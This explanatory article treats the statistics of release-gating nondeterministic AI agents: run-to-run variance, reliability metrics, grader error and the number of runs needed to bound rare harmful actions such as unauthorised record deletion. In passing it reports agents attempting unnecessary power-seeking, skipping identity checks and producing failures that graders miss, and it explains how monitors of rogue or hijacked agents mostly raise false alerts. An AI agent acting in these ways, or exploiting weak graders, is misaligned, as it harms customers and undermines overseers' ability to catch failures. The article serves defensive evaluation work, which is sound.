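# Release gating for AI agents when repeated runs give different behaviour

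## Why the same agent behaves differently from run to run, and what a release gate must decide

An AI agent is a language model combined with tools, written instructions and controlling software so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Organisations use agents to repair code, answer customers and handle records, and they update them often. Before releasing each update, someone must decide whether it is fit for use. For conventional software, that decision rests largely on tests, because a program given the same input produces the same output. An agent may produce different outputs from the same input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same test can pass on one run, meaning one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and fail on the next although nobody has changed anything. A passed test therefore shows only what happened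 on one run.

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from test evidence whether to ship an update, hold it back, or restrict it, for instance by releasing it without its most dangerous tool. The candidate version is the update being considered, and the current version is the one users have now.

The running example is an invented customer support agent that completes 200,000 runs a day and can issue refunds and delete customer records. Its owner has defined deleting a record without authorisation as the most harmful action it can take. The team has a candidate version and wants to know whether to ship it.

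### The parts of an agent and what an update can change

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a loop. The controlling software, often called a scaffold, sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a list of tools, all as text. The model generates more text, which the software interprets as an action, such as a call to the refund tool. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the agent stops or hands over to a person.

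An update can change any part of this. The team might swap the model, reword an instruction, add a tool or change how the scaffold retries a failed call. The serving system (the computers and software that run the model) can also change, and the team may never hear about it if an outside supplier hosts the model.

Changes outside the model can greatly affect test results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks with two scaffolds, and it solved 63.5% of them with one and 34.9% with the other. When the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, model scores on the same set of tasks rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A supplier's test results for a bare model are therefore rather weak evidence of how the support agent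 will perform, and the gate has to test the whole agent as it will run.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how widely probability is spread across the possible next tokens, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which a support agent has four possible next moves. At temperature 1, it looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019, or about once in fifty runs. At temperature 0.5, the chance of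 a denial falls to about one in a thousand.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always take the highest-scoring token, but on most hosted services this only partly removes the variation between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits of the sum. Servers process many users' requests together to save time, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting differences pass from layer to layer of the model and from token to token. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats this as a problem for anyone who assumes that a test at temperature 0 will give the same result every time.

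Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which researchers sent a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking it to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers substituted arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. These routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

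Exact repetition is therefore possible for an organisation that runs its own servers and accepts the drawbacks, but it is of limited use to a release gate. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, another coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. If the support agent will use sampling when it serves customers, a test at temperature 0 doesn't measure the behaviour those customers will get. Even a perfectly repeatable agent will receive the same request phrased in thousands of ways, some of which may lead to a wrongful deletion, and the owner would still need to know how often that happens.

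Tools also introduce variation. Between two runs, a database row may change, a lookup may time out, or a customer may answer a question differently. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed, the starting number for the sampler, does not remove this variation. Testers can record tool results and replay them, which helps locate the cause of a failure but also removes the time-outs and stale data that the agent will meet in use.

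Small differences then grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a task on the web framework Django. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Such early splits were normal. For DeepSWE-preview, the typical pair of runs diverged at the 5th token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the run.

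There is some evidence that longer tasks vary more from run to run. *ARIA* (2026), a study of an agent that tests car infotainment systems, repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps came out the same every time, and those of more than seven steps were less stable. But six scenarios is a very small sample, and most of the instability came from runs that ended in an error before reaching a verdict. The result is therefore stronger evidence about whether long runs finish than about whether they reach different decisions.

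### How large the variation is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports the largest of these measurements. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations, combining three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Each task gives the agent a real fault report from a software project, and automated tests check whether the agent has fixed the fault.

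Most published results come from a single pass through the tasks, so they depend partly on luck. When the researchers ran ten passes per configuration, the gap between a configuration's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with one scaffold scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed between passes. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and the spread widened in several. A team that compared two versions on one pass each could easily report a three-point improvement that did not exist.

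An average score leaves out how consistent the agent is on each task. Three measures bring that out. Suppose there are $N$ tasks and the agent attempts each one $m$ times. On task $i$ it succeeds in $c_i$ of those attempts and fails in the other $f_i = m - c_i$. Then

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}$$

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i}\binom{c_i}{k} \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i}\binom{f_i}{k}$$

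Pass@1 estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all $k$ do. For a task $i$ with $c_i$ successes in $m$ attempts, the pass^k estimate is $\binom{c_i}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$, the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in 5 of 10 attempts, only one of the 252 ways to choose 5 attempts contains only successes, so the task's pass^5 estimate is 1/252.

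With the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If every task were equally hard, with a 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% on all five. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time, solved others almost never, and had mixed results on the rest.

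*AgentLens* (2026) shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In five repetitions with one coding agent, 15 of 32 test points passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some repetitions but failed in others. The overall quality score hardly moved, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of less than one point out of 100, so an agent's average score can be steady even when many of its individual results are not.

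SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value for ranking the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the fixes or problem texts from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These faults spoil comparisons between models but do much less harm when an agent is compared with itself, because all ten passes share the same tasks, tests and memorised material. The size of the spread will differ on other work.

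The problem persists in newer tests. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, five times each. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. These figures exclude runs that failed because the test environment crashed or credit ran out.

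For an agent that can delete records, variation in what it does matters more than variation in its score. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran clinical agents five times on identical patient records and instructions and compared the medical orders they filed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 0.7, the agent filed an order at least once on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 of them, it filed an order in some runs and none in others. Yet on 22 of the 43, the benchmark returned the same failing verdict all five times. Both models in the study were small and heavily compressed, and the researchers do not expect the rates to carry over to other systems. The measurement problem still applies to the support agent, since a gate that checks only its final score could miss a deletion.

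### What the gate has to decide

Because one run shows so little, the useful measure is the probability per run, over a stated mix of tasks, that the agent will delete a record without authorisation. The support agent completes 200,000 runs a day, so a rate of one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 runs would mean two a day on average. At one per million, if runs are independent, the chance of a day without any would still be only 82%. This chance is pass^k with $k$ equal to 200,000, where a run succeeds if it makes no unauthorised deletion.

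A test can only estimate this probability. The estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a case in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a single pass. After three repetitions of each, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. Because that interval includes zero, the data were compatible with no difference between the configurations.

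A gate that works from estimates will sometimes block a good update or pass a bad one. When it blocks a good update, the organisation loses the improvements that update would have made, possibly including improvements to safety. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real worsening of a given size. A test with low power passes most updates, good or bad.

The number of passes a team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. With that spread, a team would need about 9 passes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in average score, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 36 passes per version, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

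The two errors are easier to see with harmful actions, which are far rarer than failed tasks. As an illustration, suppose the support agent's owner would accept one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 runs but would consider one in 1,000 a disaster. Suppose also that runs are independent and that the grader, the program or person who labels each run, makes no mistakes. Three possible gates would then perform as follows.

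| Gate | Chance of blocking the acceptable version | Chance of passing the disastrous version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs; hold if there is any deletion | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 runs; hold if there is any deletion | 9.5% | less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 runs; hold if there are two or more | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The first gate is nearly useless even though it allows no deletions, because nine times in ten it would pass a version that deletes 200 records a day. The second almost always blocks that version, but it also blocks about one in ten acceptable updates. The third rarely makes either error because its threshold suits the number of runs. A team has to set the rule before it sees the results, because these error rates would no longer hold if it saw one deletion in its 10,000 runs and only then decided to allow one.

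The table leaves out versions that fall between the two rates, as most real candidates probably will. A version that deletes one record without authorisation in every 10,000 runs would pass the third gate about 74% of the time and then cause about 20 such deletions a day. The option to restrict is useful here because the owner can ship the candidate with the deletion tool switched off, or with a person approving each deletion. Customers then get the rest of the update while the team gathers more runs.

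## Turning agent behaviour into a failure rate that can be measured

To report a rate such as "one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 runs", the support agent's owner must decide what to divide by, which tasks the runs come from, whether a blocked deletion counts, and who or what determines that a deletion was unauthorised. Any of these choices can change the rate severalfold, even when the agent stays the same.

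### The unit and the mix of tasks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the same events, but the share of users suggests how many people may need help, while the share of messages suggests how often the model has to respond to such a message.

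An agent's failure rate can be measured per action, per run, per user or per hour. Suppose the support agent takes ten actions in a typical run and handles 200,000 runs a day. One unauthorised deletion per 100,000 runs is then one per million actions, or one every twelve hours. A customer who contacts the agent 50 times a year has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of experiencing an unauthorised deletion that year.

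A rate per action can mislead a team that is comparing versions. If the candidate takes twenty actions where the current version took ten, and customers lose just as many records, its rate per action halves. Rates per hour suit machines that operate continuously, such as aircraft, but an agent's hourly rate rises and falls with its traffic. The run is usually the best unit for a gate because each test produces one, and both versions can attempt the same tasks. However, a run that deletes 500 records counts as only one failure, so the team should also record how many records each failure destroys.

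The failure rate also depends on what customers ask for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of demand and fixed operating conditions, and the paper argues that agents currently have none of these. Users can ask for anything, and the surrounding software and data keep changing.

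A release gate can't wait for a general solution, but its owner can state the mix it assumes. If a share $w_k$ of runs belongs to task type $k$, and the agent fails in a share $r_k$ of those runs, the overall failure rate is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose 2% of an agent's runs are requests to close an account, and the agent wrongly deletes a record in 1 of every 2,000 of those runs and never in any others. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If a price rise pushes closure requests up to 6% of traffic, the rate triples. A test set in which half the runs are closure requests would give a rate of 1 in 4,000. That test set is a sensible way to find failures, but the team must reweight its results to match ordinary traffic before comparing them with a limit set for that traffic.

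The definition should also include the agent's configuration. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, ties each reliability claim to one deployment: a particular model version, controlling software, set of tools, set of access rights and operating environment. A new tool or wider access rights can invalidate the claim. By this standard, a failure rate measured with read-only access to the customer database is weak evidence of how often an agent that can delete records from it will fail.

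### Severity and blocked attempts

Hsu and colleagues sort agent actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. The classes start with actions such as reading a file. Internal notes are reversible, messages to customers are hard to take back, and payments are irreversible. The last two classes, changing access rights and creating further agents, can expand what the agent is able to do next. The support agent's owner might measure separate failure rates for wrong refunds, disclosures of personal data and unauthorised deletions, and set stricter limits for the more severe classes.

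Some violations do no harm at the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller is the customer, so no one is harmed. But anyone who guessed a reference could get past the agent in the same way, and a test that checked only the final state of the database would count the run as a success.

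Researchers disagree about how to count harmful actions that a safeguard stops. Rabanser and colleagues instruct their grader to count a destructive action only if the agent carries it out, and to ignore harmful code that a sandbox (an isolated test environment) has blocked. Hsu and colleagues want testers to report separately any prohibited actions that the agent attempted but a safeguard blocked. Counting only completed actions is right for estimating harm to customers, but it discards evidence that is useful for judging an update.

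Suppose the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in 1 of every 1,000 runs and a permission check stops 99% of these attempts, so that 1 in 100,000 runs ends in a deletion. If an update makes attempts ten times as common, a test of 10,000 runs would contain on average 100 attempts instead of 10, but only one completed deletion instead of 0.1. A team that counted only completed deletions could easily miss the change, which would be obvious from the number of attempts. The gate still needs the rate of completed deletions as well, because the new attempts might take a form that the check handles worse.

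### Metrics for consistency and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* offers a more general set of twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness (whether the agent still performs well despite rewording, tool faults and changes of data format), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

A low pass^k score can mean that an agent is erratic or simply that it is weak. Outcome consistency measures only the first. If each of $T$ tasks has $K$ runs, and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed,

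$$C_{\text{out}} = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier formula gave zero to every task whose runs disagreed at all, until readers spotted the mistake. The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. A task with an even chance of success would score close to 0 over thousands of runs but averages 0.2 over five. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if both ran each task the same number of times.

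The other consistency metrics compare how runs proceed:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1-\overline{\text{JSD}} \qquad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1-\bar d \qquad C_{\text{res}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two runs of a task differ in the proportions of each type of action. The distance $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The bars denote averages over all pairs of runs and all tasks. For each of $M$ resources, such as time or cost, $\sigma_j/\mu_j$ is the standard deviation between runs divided by the mean. The overall consistency score is the average of $C_{\text{out}}$, $C_{\text{res}}$ and the mean of the two trajectory scores.

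Safety has two parts. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the stated rules. For each task with a violation, the worst one receives a weight $w$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Then

$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1-\mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{violation}] \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but excludes safety. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. An average would hide that 1%, so they treat any worsening in safety as a separate, hard constraint. Hsu and colleagues likewise set pass-or-fail minimums that apply however well an agent performs on average.

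The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. The support agent's owner would therefore do better to track unauthorised deletions directly than to rely on $\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}}$.

### What the test of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers and changes their bookings. The researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model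 allowed it.

They concluded that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These scales measure different things, so the narrower range doesn't by itself prove that reliability lags. Outcome consistency can also be high because an agent nearly always fails. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

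Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Three sets of τ-bench results from Princeton University show why safety needs to be reported separately: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

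| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Compliance | $S_{\text{harm}}$ | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.359 | 0.300 | 0.551 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.375 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.936 | 0.400 | 0.962 |

Compliance improved greatly after 2024. But between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.949 to 0.936, while accuracy rose by 19 points and overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. The benchmark is so small that this drop is a difference of one or two runs, far too little to show that GPT-5.5 is less safe. Still, a team watching only accuracy and overall reliability would not have known to check.

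Across all the models, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. Another model, GPT-4o, graded safety, which the researchers list as a limitation. A few grading mistakes matter little when violations occur in several per cent of tasks, but they can outnumber the failures when failures are as rare as the support agent's owner needs them to be.

### How grader error swamps rare failures

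Suppose the agent deletes a record without authorisation in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and an excellent grader catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean runs. In a million runs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean runs. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flags are real failures, and the share of runs flagged is about eleven times the true failure rate.

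In general, if $r$ is the true failure rate, $s$ the grader's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and $u$ its false-flag rate (the share of clean runs it flags), then

$$P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r+u(1-r)}$$

Graders in published tests raise far more false flags than this. The best grader in *StepShield* (2026), a test of methods for catching agents that go rogue, flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones. Since 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, about 60% of its flags were correct. If 1 run in 10,000 were rogue and the grader's error rates stayed the same, about 1 flag in 600 would be correct.

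A detector can score well on a standard summary measure and still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen hijacked run above a randomly chosen clean one 87.9% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were real. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, an estimated 0.4% of alerts would be real. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. The false-flag rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, as the failure rate does.

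### Correcting the observed rate, and when that fails

If the team knows $s$ and $u$, it can work backwards. The expected share of runs flagged is $f = s\,r + u(1-r)$, and solving for $r$ gives

$$\hat r = \frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, $(0.00109-0.001)/(0.9-0.001)$ gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

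The formula assumes that the grader flags failures more often than clean runs, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes explicit. If $s$ is close to $u$, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

When failures are rare, a small error in $u$ can cause a large error in the estimated failure rate, even with a good grader, because the numerator $f - u$ is the difference between two almost equal rates. If the true false-flag rate were 1 per 1,000 but the team believed it was 0.9, it would estimate about twice the true failure rate. If it believed 1.1, the estimate would be negative.

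The team has to estimate $s$ and $u$ from a calibration set, a collection of runs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry this uncertainty into the result. In terms of failures, their variance formula is

$$\text{Var}(\hat r)\approx\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-r)^2\,\dfrac{u(1-u)}{m_{\text{clean}}}+r^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{fail}}}}{(s-u)^2}$$

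Here $n$ is the number of runs the grader has labelled, and $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of clean and failing runs in the calibration set. Running the grader on more runs shrinks only the first term. For ordinary accuracy scores, a modest calibration set is enough. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled cases narrow the 95% interval to a width of 0.1.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the middle term dominates. Even with 100,000 clean runs labelled by people, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 1.1 in 10,000, which is larger than the rate itself. If people read 100,000 runs, ignoring the grader and counting the failures they found would give a smaller standard error, about 0.3 in 10,000.

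*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula to convert a limit on failures into a limit on flags. If the owner tolerates a failure rate $\alpha$, the matching flag rate is $u+(s-u)\alpha$. For the owner's limit of 1 deletion in 100,000 runs, that means 1,009 flags per million runs, against 1,000 for an agent that never fails. Chance alone would move the count by about 32 in either direction, which is more than the difference of 9, so no limit on raw flags could enforce this standard.

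The candidate version can also change the grader's error rates. The method of Lee and colleagues tolerates a change in how common failures are, but it requires $s$ and $u$ to stay the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions on 250 tasks with known results and found that they changed for all three model graders in the main analysis. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from noise in the estimated error rates, which the correction magnifies.

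Li also found that failed patches from more capable agents passed grading more often. If the same held for the support agent, an update could lower the measured failure rate by making failures harder to detect. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would remove a third of the failures from the corrected estimate. But if the candidate's wording raised false flags from 1 to 1.2 per 1,000 clean runs, the estimated failure rate would triple. Li therefore recommends that people check current outputs from both versions.

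### Checking the flags and auditing the rest

The usual remedy for false flags is a two-stage review, in which a model grades every run and people check those it flags. In the example, reviewers would read 1,090 runs instead of a million, discard about 1,000 and confirm 90 failures. They would not see the 10 failures that the grader missed.

To estimate how many there are, the team can have people read a random sample of unflagged runs. If the grader flags $F$ of $N$ runs, reviewers confirm $C$ of them, and an audit of $A$ unflagged runs finds $a$ failures, the estimated rate is

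$$\hat r = \frac{C}{N}+\frac{N-F}{N}\cdot\frac{a}{A}$$

This estimate needs no values for $s$ or $u$, so it stays valid if the candidate affects the grader differently. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends the same kind of audit, with known sampling probabilities, because error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. If the calibration data do not cover the agent being evaluated, the paper's protocol is to report a set of possible values instead of a single corrected rate.

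Audits need to be large, however. An audit of 10,000 unflagged runs would probably find none of the 10 missed failures. At 95% confidence, that result would still be compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed failures in the million runs, which is more than three times the 90 failures the team would have confirmed.

Planted failures are another way to measure sensitivity. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models 2,800 system administration tasks and used model graders to look for unnecessary attempts to gain power or access. The graders flagged too much at first, so the researchers revised the grading instructions and then used human labels to correct the results. The corrected rates were between 0 and about 5% per model. As a check, they also explicitly prompted models to seek power, and the graders detected it every time. A grader that catches such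 open attempts may still miss subtle ones, so planted failures probably overstate sensitivity.

For unauthorised deletions, the team can do better by starting from the database log, which lists every deletion. Suppose 20,000 of the million runs delete a record, 100 of them without authorisation. The grader then has to judge only those 20,000. With the same error rates as before, it would make about 20 false flags, and 82% of its flags would be real. False flags would probably be more common among legitimate deletions than among other runs, because legitimate deletions resemble unauthorised ones. If they were 3.3 times as common, the ratio for the hijacking detector, about 58% of flags would still be real. The audit would also be smaller, since finding no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged deletions would limit the missed ones to about 20. Where a log can record the harmful action,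 the team should therefore start from the log and use the grader only to judge authorisation. Promises, insults and false statements leave no such record, so the team has to search the full set of runs for them.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when most of what they see is harmless. Hsu and colleagues describe a test for people who approve an agent's actions. Testers occasionally insert a proposal they know is wrong and record how often the reviewer catches it. The support agent's owner could do the same with the queue of flagged runs.

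## How many runs are needed to bound a rare harmful action

The support agent's owner will accept at most one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 runs. A candidate that meets this limit will usually make no such deletion during a test, so the team will have to decide based on few or no failures. The simplest calculation assumes that runs are independent, the test tasks match real traffic and the grader detects every unauthorised deletion.

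### What a clean record rules out

If the agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the bound in 1983.

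If the test produces $k$ failures, the exact bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer falls to 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

For rare failures, this gives an upper bound of about $4.7/n$ after one failure in $n$ runs and $6.3/n$ after two. The table shows how many runs a team needs to bring the upper bound down to a given rate, and how many deletions a day that rate would mean for an agent that runs 200,000 times a day.

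| Rate to rule out | Runs, no failures | Runs, one failure | Runs, two failures | Deletions a day at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million | 1 every five days |

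A result of 3,000 clean runs is compatible with 200 unauthorised deletions a day. Showing that the agent meets the owner's limit takes about 300,000 clean runs, or a day and a half of its normal traffic. A statistics package may report an upper bound of $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$ after a clean test, because it calculates a two-sided interval with 2.5% in each tail. If the grader catches only 90% of deletions, the bound is weaker, and the team has to divide it by 0.9.

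A version needs to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. One that wrongly deletes a record in 1 of every million runs is ten times better than the owner requires, yet it would fail a test of 300,000 runs with no wrong deletions allowed about 26% of the time. If the team plans 474,000 runs and allows one wrong deletion, the chance of failing falls to 8%. With 630,000 runs and two allowed, it falls to 3%. All three tests would pass a version exactly at the limit 5% of the time.

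Small tests err in the other direction, by passing agents that take rare harmful actions. Even if the team extended the earlier 100-run gate to 300 runs, an agent that wrongly deletes a record once in 1,000 runs would have a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of passing.

Kaur offers another way to judge a clean result, based on how far it should move someone who is unsure whether the failure rate is $p$ or half of $p$. After 520 clean trials, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, but by a factor of only 1.3 if it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. In the second case, a single failure in the 520 trials would be stronger evidence than a clean result, shifting the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5. Kaur applied this standard to eight evaluation suites and found them large enough for common harms but several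 orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The daily figures in the table assume that each run starts afresh, but some harms build up over several attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tests that split a dangerous task into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each one. In their example, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. A support agent whose memory lasts between conversations might keep its progress in this way.

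### Why ten runs of one task are not ten independent runs

Whether an agent deletes a record probably depends on the task, so repeating the same tasks may not show how often deletions would occur on others. Suppose a team runs each of 300 test tasks ten times and sees no deletions. Those 3,000 runs would not justify claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 if the agent deletes records only when a customer asks to merge two accounts and none of the tasks involves a merger. Even a thousand repeats of each task would not produce a deletion.

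The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly failures cluster by task. If $p_i$ is the failure rate on task $i$ and $p$ is the average over all tasks,

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{p(1-p)}$$

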